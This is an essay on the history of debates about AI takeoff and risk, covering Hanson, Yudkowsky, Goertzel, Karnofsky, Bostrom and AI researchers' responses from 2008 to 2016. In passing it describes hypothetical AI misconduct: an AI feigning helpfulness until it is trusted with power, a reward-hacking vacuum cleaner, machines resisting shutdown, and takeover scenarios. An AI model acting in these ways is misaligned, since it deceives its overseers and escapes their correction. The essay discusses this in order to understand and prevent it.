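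*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Thousands of readers followed the debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it soon leaves everybody else behind.

Hanson expected rapid change. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Each transition therefore made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Another jump of that size would produce an economy that doubles every three weeks to three months. But he expected many firms to share in that growth, as they had in the industrial era.

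To explain why, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and come out of hiding when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

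The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had a skilled team and foresaw the future in unusual detail, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

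Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. A few crucial design choices widen the gap, and so does any advantage that makes the winner of one round more likely to win the next. Information leaks narrow it, because rivals copy what they learn. Shared standards make copying easier, and firms that buy from one another pass some of their gains to their suppliers. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he saw this as a good sign.

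But leaks protect people less when growth is fast. A firm three months behind the leader has about 1 percent less capacity if the economy doubles every 15 years, but only an eighth of the leader's capacity if it doubles every month. Hanson's forecast of very fast growth therefore weakens his case that there would be many winners, unless copying speeds up as much as everything else.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive, but the same human brains still had to think of the next tool. An AI that improves its own thinking becomes a better designer with each improvement. Yudkowsky thought recursivity explained why human brains had come to dominate the world while Engelbart had not.

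His favourite precedent was the brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only people have built cities and spacecraft. A fairly small change in design can therefore make an enormous difference in ability. That is a good argument against expecting a machine's abilities to grow in proportion to the work people put into it.

It is weaker as an argument that one project will win. Chimpanzees couldn't copy the human brain, but farmers could copy their neighbours' methods. Rival AI projects seem more like the farmers, since their researchers read the same papers and change employers. They would become more like humans and chimpanzees if the leading machine made its own discoveries and kept them secret. Yudkowsky expected something like this, and pointed out that projects with different values have less reason to share than Engelbart had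 when he showed the mouse to other scientists.

Hanson's critics also doubted that we can learn much about a fourth transition from three past ones. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* compares the problem to predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. The sensible method is to work out the explosion's effects, whatever the trend in earlier explosions. This is a fair objection to Hanson's growth figures, but his points about leaks and small improvements do describe causes.

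In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and useful safety work usually starts from a concrete design. This is reasonable if problems appear gradually and in many places, but if one machine can go from harmless to unstoppable in a week, the first clear sign may come too late to help.

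### Fizzle, steady growth or explosion

A small model illustrates what the two men needed to know. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 100 and its first round of self-improvement adds 10 points. Each later gain is the previous gain multiplied by a fixed number, called the return.

| Return on each round | Ability after 10 rounds | Ability after 20 rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | Fizzle |
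| 1 | 200 | 300 | Steady growth |
| 1.5 | 1,233 | 66,585 | Explosion |

With a return of 0.5, an initial gain of 10 is followed by gains of 5 and 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20, whereas with a return of 1.5 the next gains are 15 and 22.5, and they keep growing.

In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a soft takeoff is unlikely because it requires returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He had also pointed out how narrow this middle case is in his comparison with a nuclear reactor.

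A much wider range of returns can produce steady growth if other people keep contributing. Suppose the return is only 0.5, but outside researchers add 10 points in every round. The gains then settle at 20 points a round and ability grows steadily, although self-improvement alone would have fizzled. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly wrote that if humans add skills to the AI one at a time, its self-improvement will start more gently. Steady growth with outside contributions is roughly the scenario Hanson expected. It could still turn into an explosion if the return later rose above 1.

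The return may also fall as the easy improvements run out. *Why AI May Not Foom* points out that a program that is already 25 percent efficient can double its efficiency only twice, so much depends on how efficient the first program is. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method takes about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. But the good method is already close to the theoretical minimum, so nobody will find another improvement of that size. Nobody in 2008 knew whether intelligence was more like the slow sorting method or the good one.

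### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

When Goertzel wrote on his blog about his AI project, OpenCog, several of the institute's followers commented that they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. The institute itself had helped pay for the start of OpenCog in 2008. Goertzel answered in 2010 in an essay also published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

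He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but said that he had never found a clear argument for the claim, so he put one together himself. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people.
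2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. If the machine that takes off doesn't have a provably friendly design, it is highly likely to have no respect for our right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, although he wondered whether enough intelligence brings a feeling of connection with other minds. He agreed much less with the rest. He considered human values robust because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected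 the path to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds that a hard takeoff would turn out well or badly, but he expected experiments with early systems to teach people what those odds depend on.

The easiest way to judge the second premise is to ask whether a machine with slightly wrong values would produce a slightly worse result or fail as badly as one with very wrong values. Goertzel's evidence from history shows that human values can vary a good deal without disaster, but the people who held those values shared most of their needs and could overthrow a ruler whose values they hated. His critics replied that a machine powerful enough to remake the world would carry every error in its goals to an extreme. This reply depends on the third premise, because a machine that people can still correct doesn't need perfect values at the start.

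Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a machine safe. Such a proof would rest on present-day physics, which might turn out to be wrong. It would also need a precise definition of safety, and people mostly understand their values through experience and empathy, without being able to write them down. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any intelligent machine practical to run would be partly unpredictable.

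He proposed to start with modest systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot maids and assistants for scientists. Researchers would study both the intelligence and the ethics of these systems and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technology. Engineers usually learn through this kind of experiment, which would produce evidence that the institute's mathematics couldn't.

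The plan has a weak point near the end. Goertzel lists a pause as one of the choices, but a few paragraphs later he writes that the human race is not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If he was right, the early experiments could show that the next step was deadly and somebody would take it anyway. The plan also faces an objection Yudkowsky had raised against Bill Hibbard, that good behaviour in a weak machine may not last once the machine is strong. A robot maid, for example, may never have harmed anyone only because it never had the opportunity.

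Goertzel wanted to go ahead mainly because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure. He was also more worried about malicious people with early AI, or with other new technologies, than about a hard takeoff. He suggested that anyone who held back beneficial AI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma". Max More had made a similar argument against Bill Joy. The argument works only if the chance of catastrophe is small, and Goertzel had just said that he couldn't estimate how a hard takeoff would turn out. He was right, though, that showing a disaster is possible doesn't show that it's likely, and the institute's followers often wrote as if it did.

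The two sides had a lot in common. When Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began a public exchange in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, they agreed that involuntary death is bad, that technology could prevent it, and that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel had claimed in 2010 that Bostrom, like Hanson and Kurzweil, didn't accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom became a doubtful example in 2014, when he published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that advanced AI might be a major existential risk. The following year, Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's case alongside Yudkowsky's in a long journal article also titled *Superintelligence*.

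### The same quarrel in 2025

When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Goertzel wrote in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that neither their arguments nor the core of his answer was new. He recalled that Yudkowsky visited his company in New York in 2000 to persuade its staff to consider stopping their work, and on the same visit showed him a programming language for building AI. Goertzel may be combining memories from different years, since Yudkowsky's plan from early 2000 was to build AI as fast as possible.

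Refining an earlier point, Goertzel now accepted that a randomly chosen mind probably wouldn't care about people, but said nobody is going to choose one at random, because developers start with human knowledge and try to make something that serves at least some people. He called the results our "mind children", Moravec's phrase. This answers the first premise well, but it leaves open whether training gives a machine the values its makers intended. The book's case depends mostly on the claim that it doesn't.

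Goertzel's evidence that intelligence and kindness go together was that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people feel for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. But mammals also raise their young, so natural selection favours affection in them whether or not they are clever. Octopuses are clever, yet they live mostly alone and sometimes eat each other. Goertzel had a stronger argument when he pointed out that developers can influence the behaviour of language models through training. This suggests that people can teach a machine values, at least while it is weak.

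A commenter on the essay noted that the book's warning is about machines built with anything like current techniques, so it doesn't rule out beneficial AI. Goertzel partly shares the worry about current techniques. He thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence, and he wants a machine better able to reflect on what it does, so he is building a system called Hyperon on different principles.

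He also wants thousands or millions of people to develop and govern AI together, since a small elite might give it narrow goals. Open development helps people find mistakes in software, but it also gives the technology to everyone who can use it, including the least careful, which was Joy's fear about engineered germs. Whether openness is safer depends on whether the many careful users can stop a careless one.

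### An adviser that never acts

Karnofsky came to the subject because people kept asking him whether to donate to the institute. He ran GiveWell, which recommends charities, with Elie Hassenfeld. In an early post on the GiveWell blog, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

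Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was hopeful because he thought nobody had to gamble on getting a superintelligence's goal right before switching it on. He was more pessimistic than the institute about how such a gamble would turn out. He supposed that the institute had built a superintelligence with a goal the institute believed to be friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster when someone switched the machine on at more than 90 percent, because complicated plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

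His alternative was an AI that works like Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores them, and displays the best one. If the driver doesn't like it, she asks for another. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, and described the difference as a choice between two sets of instructions:

- A tool works out which action would best achieve some result, then explains the action and its likely consequences to the user.
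- An agent works out which action would best achieve the result, then carries it out.

The first half is the same in both. If programmers can separate the halves, they can leave out the instruction to act. Such a tool wouldn't want anything, so it would have no reason to deceive its user. It could help people design a safe agent, and might make all earlier work on friendliness obsolete. Karnofsky complained that the institute had hardly discussed the idea and assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

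Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" sounds safe only when stated in English. A program that considers more plans than any person could read has to decide which to show and how to explain them, and somebody has to specify what counts as a good explanation. One reader gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. A machine that scores itself on how accurately he understands the situation tells him that he will soon die whatever he does. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

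Yudkowsky had a less contrived example. If a chess program recommends a move and its owner asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A machine might also recommend a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a cure for cancer, and no human could check the prediction by reading the sequence. A person's approval adds safety only when that person understands what they are approving. The jailers in Vernor Vinge's thought experiment had the same problem with their prisoner's helpful advice.

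Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only advises people. Cars correct skids without waiting for the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares too quickly for anyone to approve each order. People let machines act on their own when getting approval first would be impractical. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, added that if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent. If each of ten teams has a 90 percent chance of resisting the temptation to build an agent, the chance that all ten resist is about 35 percent.

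Karnofsky had anticipated the seventh team, arguing that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to stop and apply the institute's theory of friendliness. He thought the world would need security measures against such people, which more mathematics wouldn't provide. The institute had no strong answer and eventually turned to policy.

His last objection was to a sudden jump. He expected specialised programs to keep getting better and to change the world so much that theories from 2012 would no longer apply. He had told Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, that some of its work seemed like trying to design Facebook before the internet. Tallinn, in their exchange published by GiveWell (2011), wanted tools that would make development safer, such as hidden tripwires that shut an AI down if it starts behaving abnormally. Muehlhauser answered that the case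 for safety research didn't need a sudden jump. If machines will eventually do most work and may not do what we like, he argued, people should start preparing even if the change is slow.

### Doubts about the institute

Karnofsky also found the institute weak by the standards he would apply to any charity. It claimed unusual insight into rational thinking but had few achievements outsiders could recognise. Former employees had stolen $118,803 in 2009, about 22 percent of that year's budget. Few people with relevant expertise had endorsed its arguments. Supporters pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both speak at the Summits, Karnofsky thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suggested that withholding money from the institute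 would probably do more for its mission than donating.

Muehlhauser accepted much of this. Before Karnofsky published, Muehlhauser told him that his complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing by the institute. The institute had tightened its financial controls and won court judgments against the two thieves. Muehlhauser said it had spent most of its time building a movement because it didn't yet have the money or the mathematicians for serious research. How well the institute was run doesn't bear on whether superintelligence is dangerous, but it does bear on whether the institute was likely to solve the problem.

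### Karnofsky changes his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had gone from sceptic to advocate. By then he also led Open Philanthropy, which later became a major donor to MIRI.

He had originally wondered why so few experts seemed worried, and guessed that they had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at what those counterarguments were. In the longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly hadn't thought about the danger, or were afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it. He expected researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's book, and was surprised when it was well received. None of the critics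 he read used his argument about tools. He concluded that there was no field of experts on the question.

This removed one of his reasons for doubting the danger, but it wasn't evidence that the danger was large, since people who have never considered a problem don't provide evidence either way. His technical reason was stronger. He had learned more about reinforcement learning and thought it might make an agent much easier to build than a tool. Modern neural networks were also very hard to inspect, so he could no longer count on a machine showing its reasoning clearly. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

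By the summer of 2025 Karnofsky was working at the AI company Anthropic. His wife co-founded the company and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in its success. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rated humanity's handling of advanced AI "pretty close to a 0" out of ten, yet he gave roughly a 50% chance of a good outcome even if people stayed reckless. He thought the first AIs near human level might have somewhat wrong goals without all seeking power, and that fairly simple precautions would let people get useful work out of them. A few months of such work might amount to millions of person-years of research, much of which could go into making the next AIs safe.

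That is close to Goertzel's plan to learn from early systems, except that the early systems would do much of the learning. Karnofsky himself described the greatest difficulty with this approach, which is that an AI that wanted power might do best to do nothing wrong, be as helpful as possible, and wait until people had put it in charge of everything. Researchers studying it would see only good behaviour unless they found a way to look inside it.

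### Where they stood

Each man's optimism depended on his answers to four questions. The answers are connected, because a slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up, lets people correct values that are slightly wrong, and gives them more chances to learn from early machines.

| | How fast is the takeoff? | One project or many? | Must the values be exact? | Do early systems teach us enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
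| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Probably abrupt | One could pull far ahead | Yes, a near miss could be fatal | No, because a weak machine can't show what it would do when strong |
| Hanson, 2008–2019 | Very fast growth, spread across the economy | Many | Mainly if one competitor dominates | Yes, signs of trouble should appear in time |
| Goertzel, 2010–2025 | Abrupt only after AI has visibly reached a high human level | Many, which he also thinks safer | No, human values are robust | Yes, if people study them before going further |
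| Karnofsky, 2012 | Doubted a sudden jump | His case didn't depend on it | Nobody could be sure of getting them right, so start with tools | Yes, tools allow safe experiments |
| Karnofsky, 2025 | A few months near human level might be enough time | Several companies, whose AIs could help catch rogue ones | Somewhat wrong values may be survivable at first | Perhaps, if people use the time well |

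## How did AI researchers receive the warnings between 2009 and 2016?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky guessed that AI researchers had good answers to the warnings but weren't bothering to state them. A group of leading researchers had considered the danger three years earlier and decided it was small, but they didn't publish an argument that would have settled his doubts.

### Asilomar, 2009

AAAI, the main scientific society for AI research, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known critics of the warnings. None came from the Singularity Institute. AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed and how that would change society, and to respond to the fear of losing control of intelligent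 machines, citing I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge's singularity.

Nineteen people met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) admitted that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place" for reflection. They liked the symbolism but didn't want anyone to read too much into it. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and had recently halted some of their own research, whereas AI researchers said openly that they were a little disappointed with progress in their field.

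The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The members who studied these questions suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". But they wanted more research on how to check the way complex systems will behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Other members worried about nearer-term dangers, such as malicious software that studies a person for a long time and then secretly acts against them. They knew of no such attack but advised preparing for one.

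Horvitz and Selman reported the panel's confidence without saying which step of Good's argument was wrong. Slow progress is a reason to expect powerful AI late, but it doesn't show that the machines will be safe. The panel was also less united than the report suggests. David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, thought that machines would inevitably learn to design better machines and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario", according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Horvitz told an interviewer that the stakes justified some work even if the chance of disaster was small.

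AI researchers' attitudes changed within about five years. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described a new long-running study that grew out of the panel and included the loss of control to superintelligences among its topics.

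### What the famous people said

In spring 2014, Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an article in The Independent prompted by *Transcendence*, a new film about a scientist who becomes a superintelligent computer. They wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They thought an explosive transition was possible but gave no date for it. Their main complaint was that hardly anyone outside four nonprofits, including MIRI, was doing serious research on the problem. They compared this to an alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. The article's title, *Stephen Hawking*, names only one of the four, but Russell's opinion was the one that should have surprised people, because he had co-written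 the standard textbook on AI.

That summer Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that people will keep making AI better at planning and science because both are useful, until AI does much of the work of improving AI and sets off an intelligence explosion. The resulting machine could have almost any goal, and almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and remove threats. Good behaviour in the laboratory wouldn't prove much, because a weak machine might have no better option. Bostrom concluded that people need to work out how to control a superintelligence before they build one.

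Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made most of these points, but Bostrom, an Oxford professor, put them together in a book that AI researchers were willing to read. He didn't claim that superintelligent machines were near. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median estimates were a 50 percent chance of machines able to do most human jobs by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to later dates.

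Elon Musk recommended the book and, in a remark quoted in *Superintelligence FAQ*, called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat". While answering questions online in January 2015, Bill Gates said that he was concerned too and didn't understand why some people weren't. He expected the trouble to come a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs. In an online comment that soon disappeared, Musk suggested that something seriously dangerous might happen sooner, within ten years.

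Hawking made his most famous remark on AI in December 2014, when the BBC asked about the new software he used to communicate. *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the BBC's report, quotes him as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In the longer version reproduced by Imperial College London, he called the primitive AI of the day very useful but feared that a machine equal to people would redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. He had made the same comparison in 2001, when he also urged connecting brains to computers as a remedy, but he did not repeat that proposal in 2014.

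The four scientists had mostly asked for research, and Bostrom did not expect advanced AI to be evil or to arrive soon. But the headlines could easily have led readers to believe that a group of geniuses expected evil robots soon.

### A letter almost anyone could sign

The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by Tegmark, brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. An open letter followed on 11 January. Over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more signed later.

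The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. Yudkowsky signed it, as did Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, who had each spent years arguing with him. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading researchers on neural networks, also signed. Etzioni did too, which shows how little a signature revealed about a person's fear of superintelligence. The press read more into the letter. The headline summary of CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described it as addressing concerns about AI "developing beyond human control".

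The attached research agenda was more specific. In its published form, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly, according to its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether those requirements were the right ones.
- Security is about keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
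- Control is about whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

They illustrated the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. If a room has 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it once scores 100, and a robot that cleans up the same dirt ten times scores 1,000, though the floor is no cleaner. An engineer could prove that the second robot meets its requirement. Norbert Wiener's war machine had the same fault, since it won on points but lost the country.

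The agenda applied the same four headings to much more capable machines. Some of the long-term problems came from MIRI, such as how a program that rewrites itself can trust its successor, and how to build a machine that doesn't resist being switched off. Russell and his colleagues quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion but also its call for more research. They argued that people insure their homes without expecting a fire, so even a small but non-negligible chance of disaster justifies a modest investment. This is a good argument for funding some research, but it doesn't establish how much to spend or what to do if the research fails.

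On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for a grant programme. He said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed. The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky led, recommended adding $1,186,000.

Most of the projects would have interested people who had never heard of superintelligence. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, wanted AI systems to detect situations their designers hadn't foreseen and then act cautiously or ask for help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University planned to make systems explain their decisions, and another team studied who is liable when an AI causes harm. Owain Evans wanted programs to learn people's preferences by observing them, even though people procrastinate and act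 on impulse. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein received one of the few grants aimed directly at superintelligence. Android Authority nevertheless announced in a 2015 headline that the projects would "stop an AI taking over the world".

### The vacuum cleaner that doesn't know people exist

Rodney Brooks, who had left MIT to run a robotics company, answered the warnings in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, November 2014), which told readers to relax. He argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people. The new learning methods, he said, let a machine recognise a cat in a picture but gave it no goals and no understanding of what a cat is. He thought it a mistake to worry that people would develop malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. With spectacular luck, he wrote, they might have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard"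 within thirty years. Good had also started with a lizard, but he thought that building one would be most of the work.

His best example was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner that his previous company made. It finds its way around furniture and goes back over dirty patches, but it has no concept of people and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

That is reassuring about a Roomba, which weighs a few kilograms, but much less so about a machine able to rearrange a city. The replies to Brooks made this point in various ways. Russell wrote that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a goal that people had specified badly, not "spooky emergent consciousness". If the goal depends on only some of the things the machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes. For example, a machine told only to deliver parcels quickly may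 drive as fast as the engine allows, because its goal doesn't include the safety of pedestrians. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), which quotes Russell's reply, adds a real case of software doing harm without malice. In 2012 faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and lost $440 million. The philosopher John Searle had objected, in his review of Bostrom's book, that computers have no real motives because they aren't conscious. MIRI answered that the chess computer Deep Blue beats its opponents without being conscious. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected more convincingly that being smart is different from wanting something, and that people who expect a machine to seize power are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto it.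 Bostrom agreed that intelligence and motives are different, but his argument didn't depend on the machine wanting power for its own sake.

Brooks's argument about timing was stronger. More computing power alone doesn't produce understanding, and he noted that people had been flying for over a century before anyone made an aircraft land on a branch like a bird. But he also cited a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and he concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive. Kaj Sotala, a co-author of the study, found it curious that Brooks then confidently put it centuries away. If nobody knows, it might also come early. Some of the movement's readers sided with Brooks. One commenter in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* agreed with most of what he wrote and thought that safety research was probably premature.

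### Overpopulation on Mars

By 2015 Ng had built AI systems at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. He said that year that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, but thought people would have plenty of time to deal with them.

The joke has a serious argument behind it, which is that the people who eventually face a problem know much more about it than those who plan for it long before. Someone planning Martian cities in 1900 would have got nearly everything wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt led a team, funded by Musk's grant programme, that was studying the trade-off between working on problems now and leaving them until later. He noted in his summary that many more people may work on the distant problems later, while the near ones have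 to be solved now or never.

Whether waiting is safe depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose it takes 20 years. If the machine is certain to arrive in 50 years, people can safely wait 30. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it arrives within 25 years, waiting five years means accepting about a one-in-ten chance of being late. MIRI observed that knowing powerful AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AI was 250 years away. Ng's comparison also leaves out that he and his colleagues were being paid to make machines more intelligent, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. Russell later suggested a closer comparison, in which people plan to move to Mars without considering what they will breathe there.

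### Etzioni counts the experts

Etzioni, who now ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a different complaint: the frightening picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", according to Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). A machine can be very good at solving problems without deciding which ones to solve. Karnofsky had made a similar distinction between tools and agents, and it faced the same difficulty, that people have good commercial reasons to let machines act on their own. Etzioni knew this, having written with Daniel Weld in 1994 that society would reject autonomous programs without "some credible means of making them safe".

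In 2016 he tried to settle what experts thought. That March, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and important contributions. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty people answered, or 41 percent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results as percentages, from which the numbers of people follow:

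| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported that 92 percent of the fellows put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His headline was that experts don't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He also printed comments from the fellows, including one who expected superintelligence to take centuries and another who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger", as BioEdge reported.

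Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so he was surprised to be counted among the unworried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat, and that his results could equally have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts consider it inevitable. They added that many people who worry about climate change also expect the worst of it in more than 25 years. Bostrom had asked about the danger in his own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

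Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey measured. Their own figure isn't very reliable either, because only 29 of the 100 researchers replied, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. Etzioni's survey is decent evidence that few experts expected superintelligence before 2041, but Bostrom hadn't claimed otherwise. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

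### The movement and its new allies

The friendly-AI movement had wanted this kind of attention for fifteen years and was pleased to get it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford publicised the article by Hawking and his colleagues, which had mentioned the institute. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser signed the open letter, although it asked for much less than they thought necessary.

Safety advocates then spent much effort correcting misconceptions among their allies' admirers. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research explained that they feared a machine would wipe people out as a side effect of something else, not that it would "wake up" and hate them. They also expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start early because the research might take decades. Tegmark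 said the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracts from the real issues.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written for LessWrong and now wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, disputed the claim that real AI researchers weren't worried. In May 2015 he listed ten living researchers who took superintelligence seriously, along with Turing and Good. They included Russell, McAllester, DeepMind's Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended the list to the Future of Life Institute's readers within days. The list showed that the subject had respectable supporters, but they were a mixed group, because Alexander had included anyone with strong views on either a coming singularity or an extreme risk. Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to robots taking over.

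A reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to become AI researchers. Alexander answered that if AI researchers are too biased to trust and everyone else is too ignorant, there is nobody left to ask. Researchers could also be biased against dramatic forecasts. LeCun had complained in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", and a researcher who remembers losing funding has a reason to play such forecasts down.

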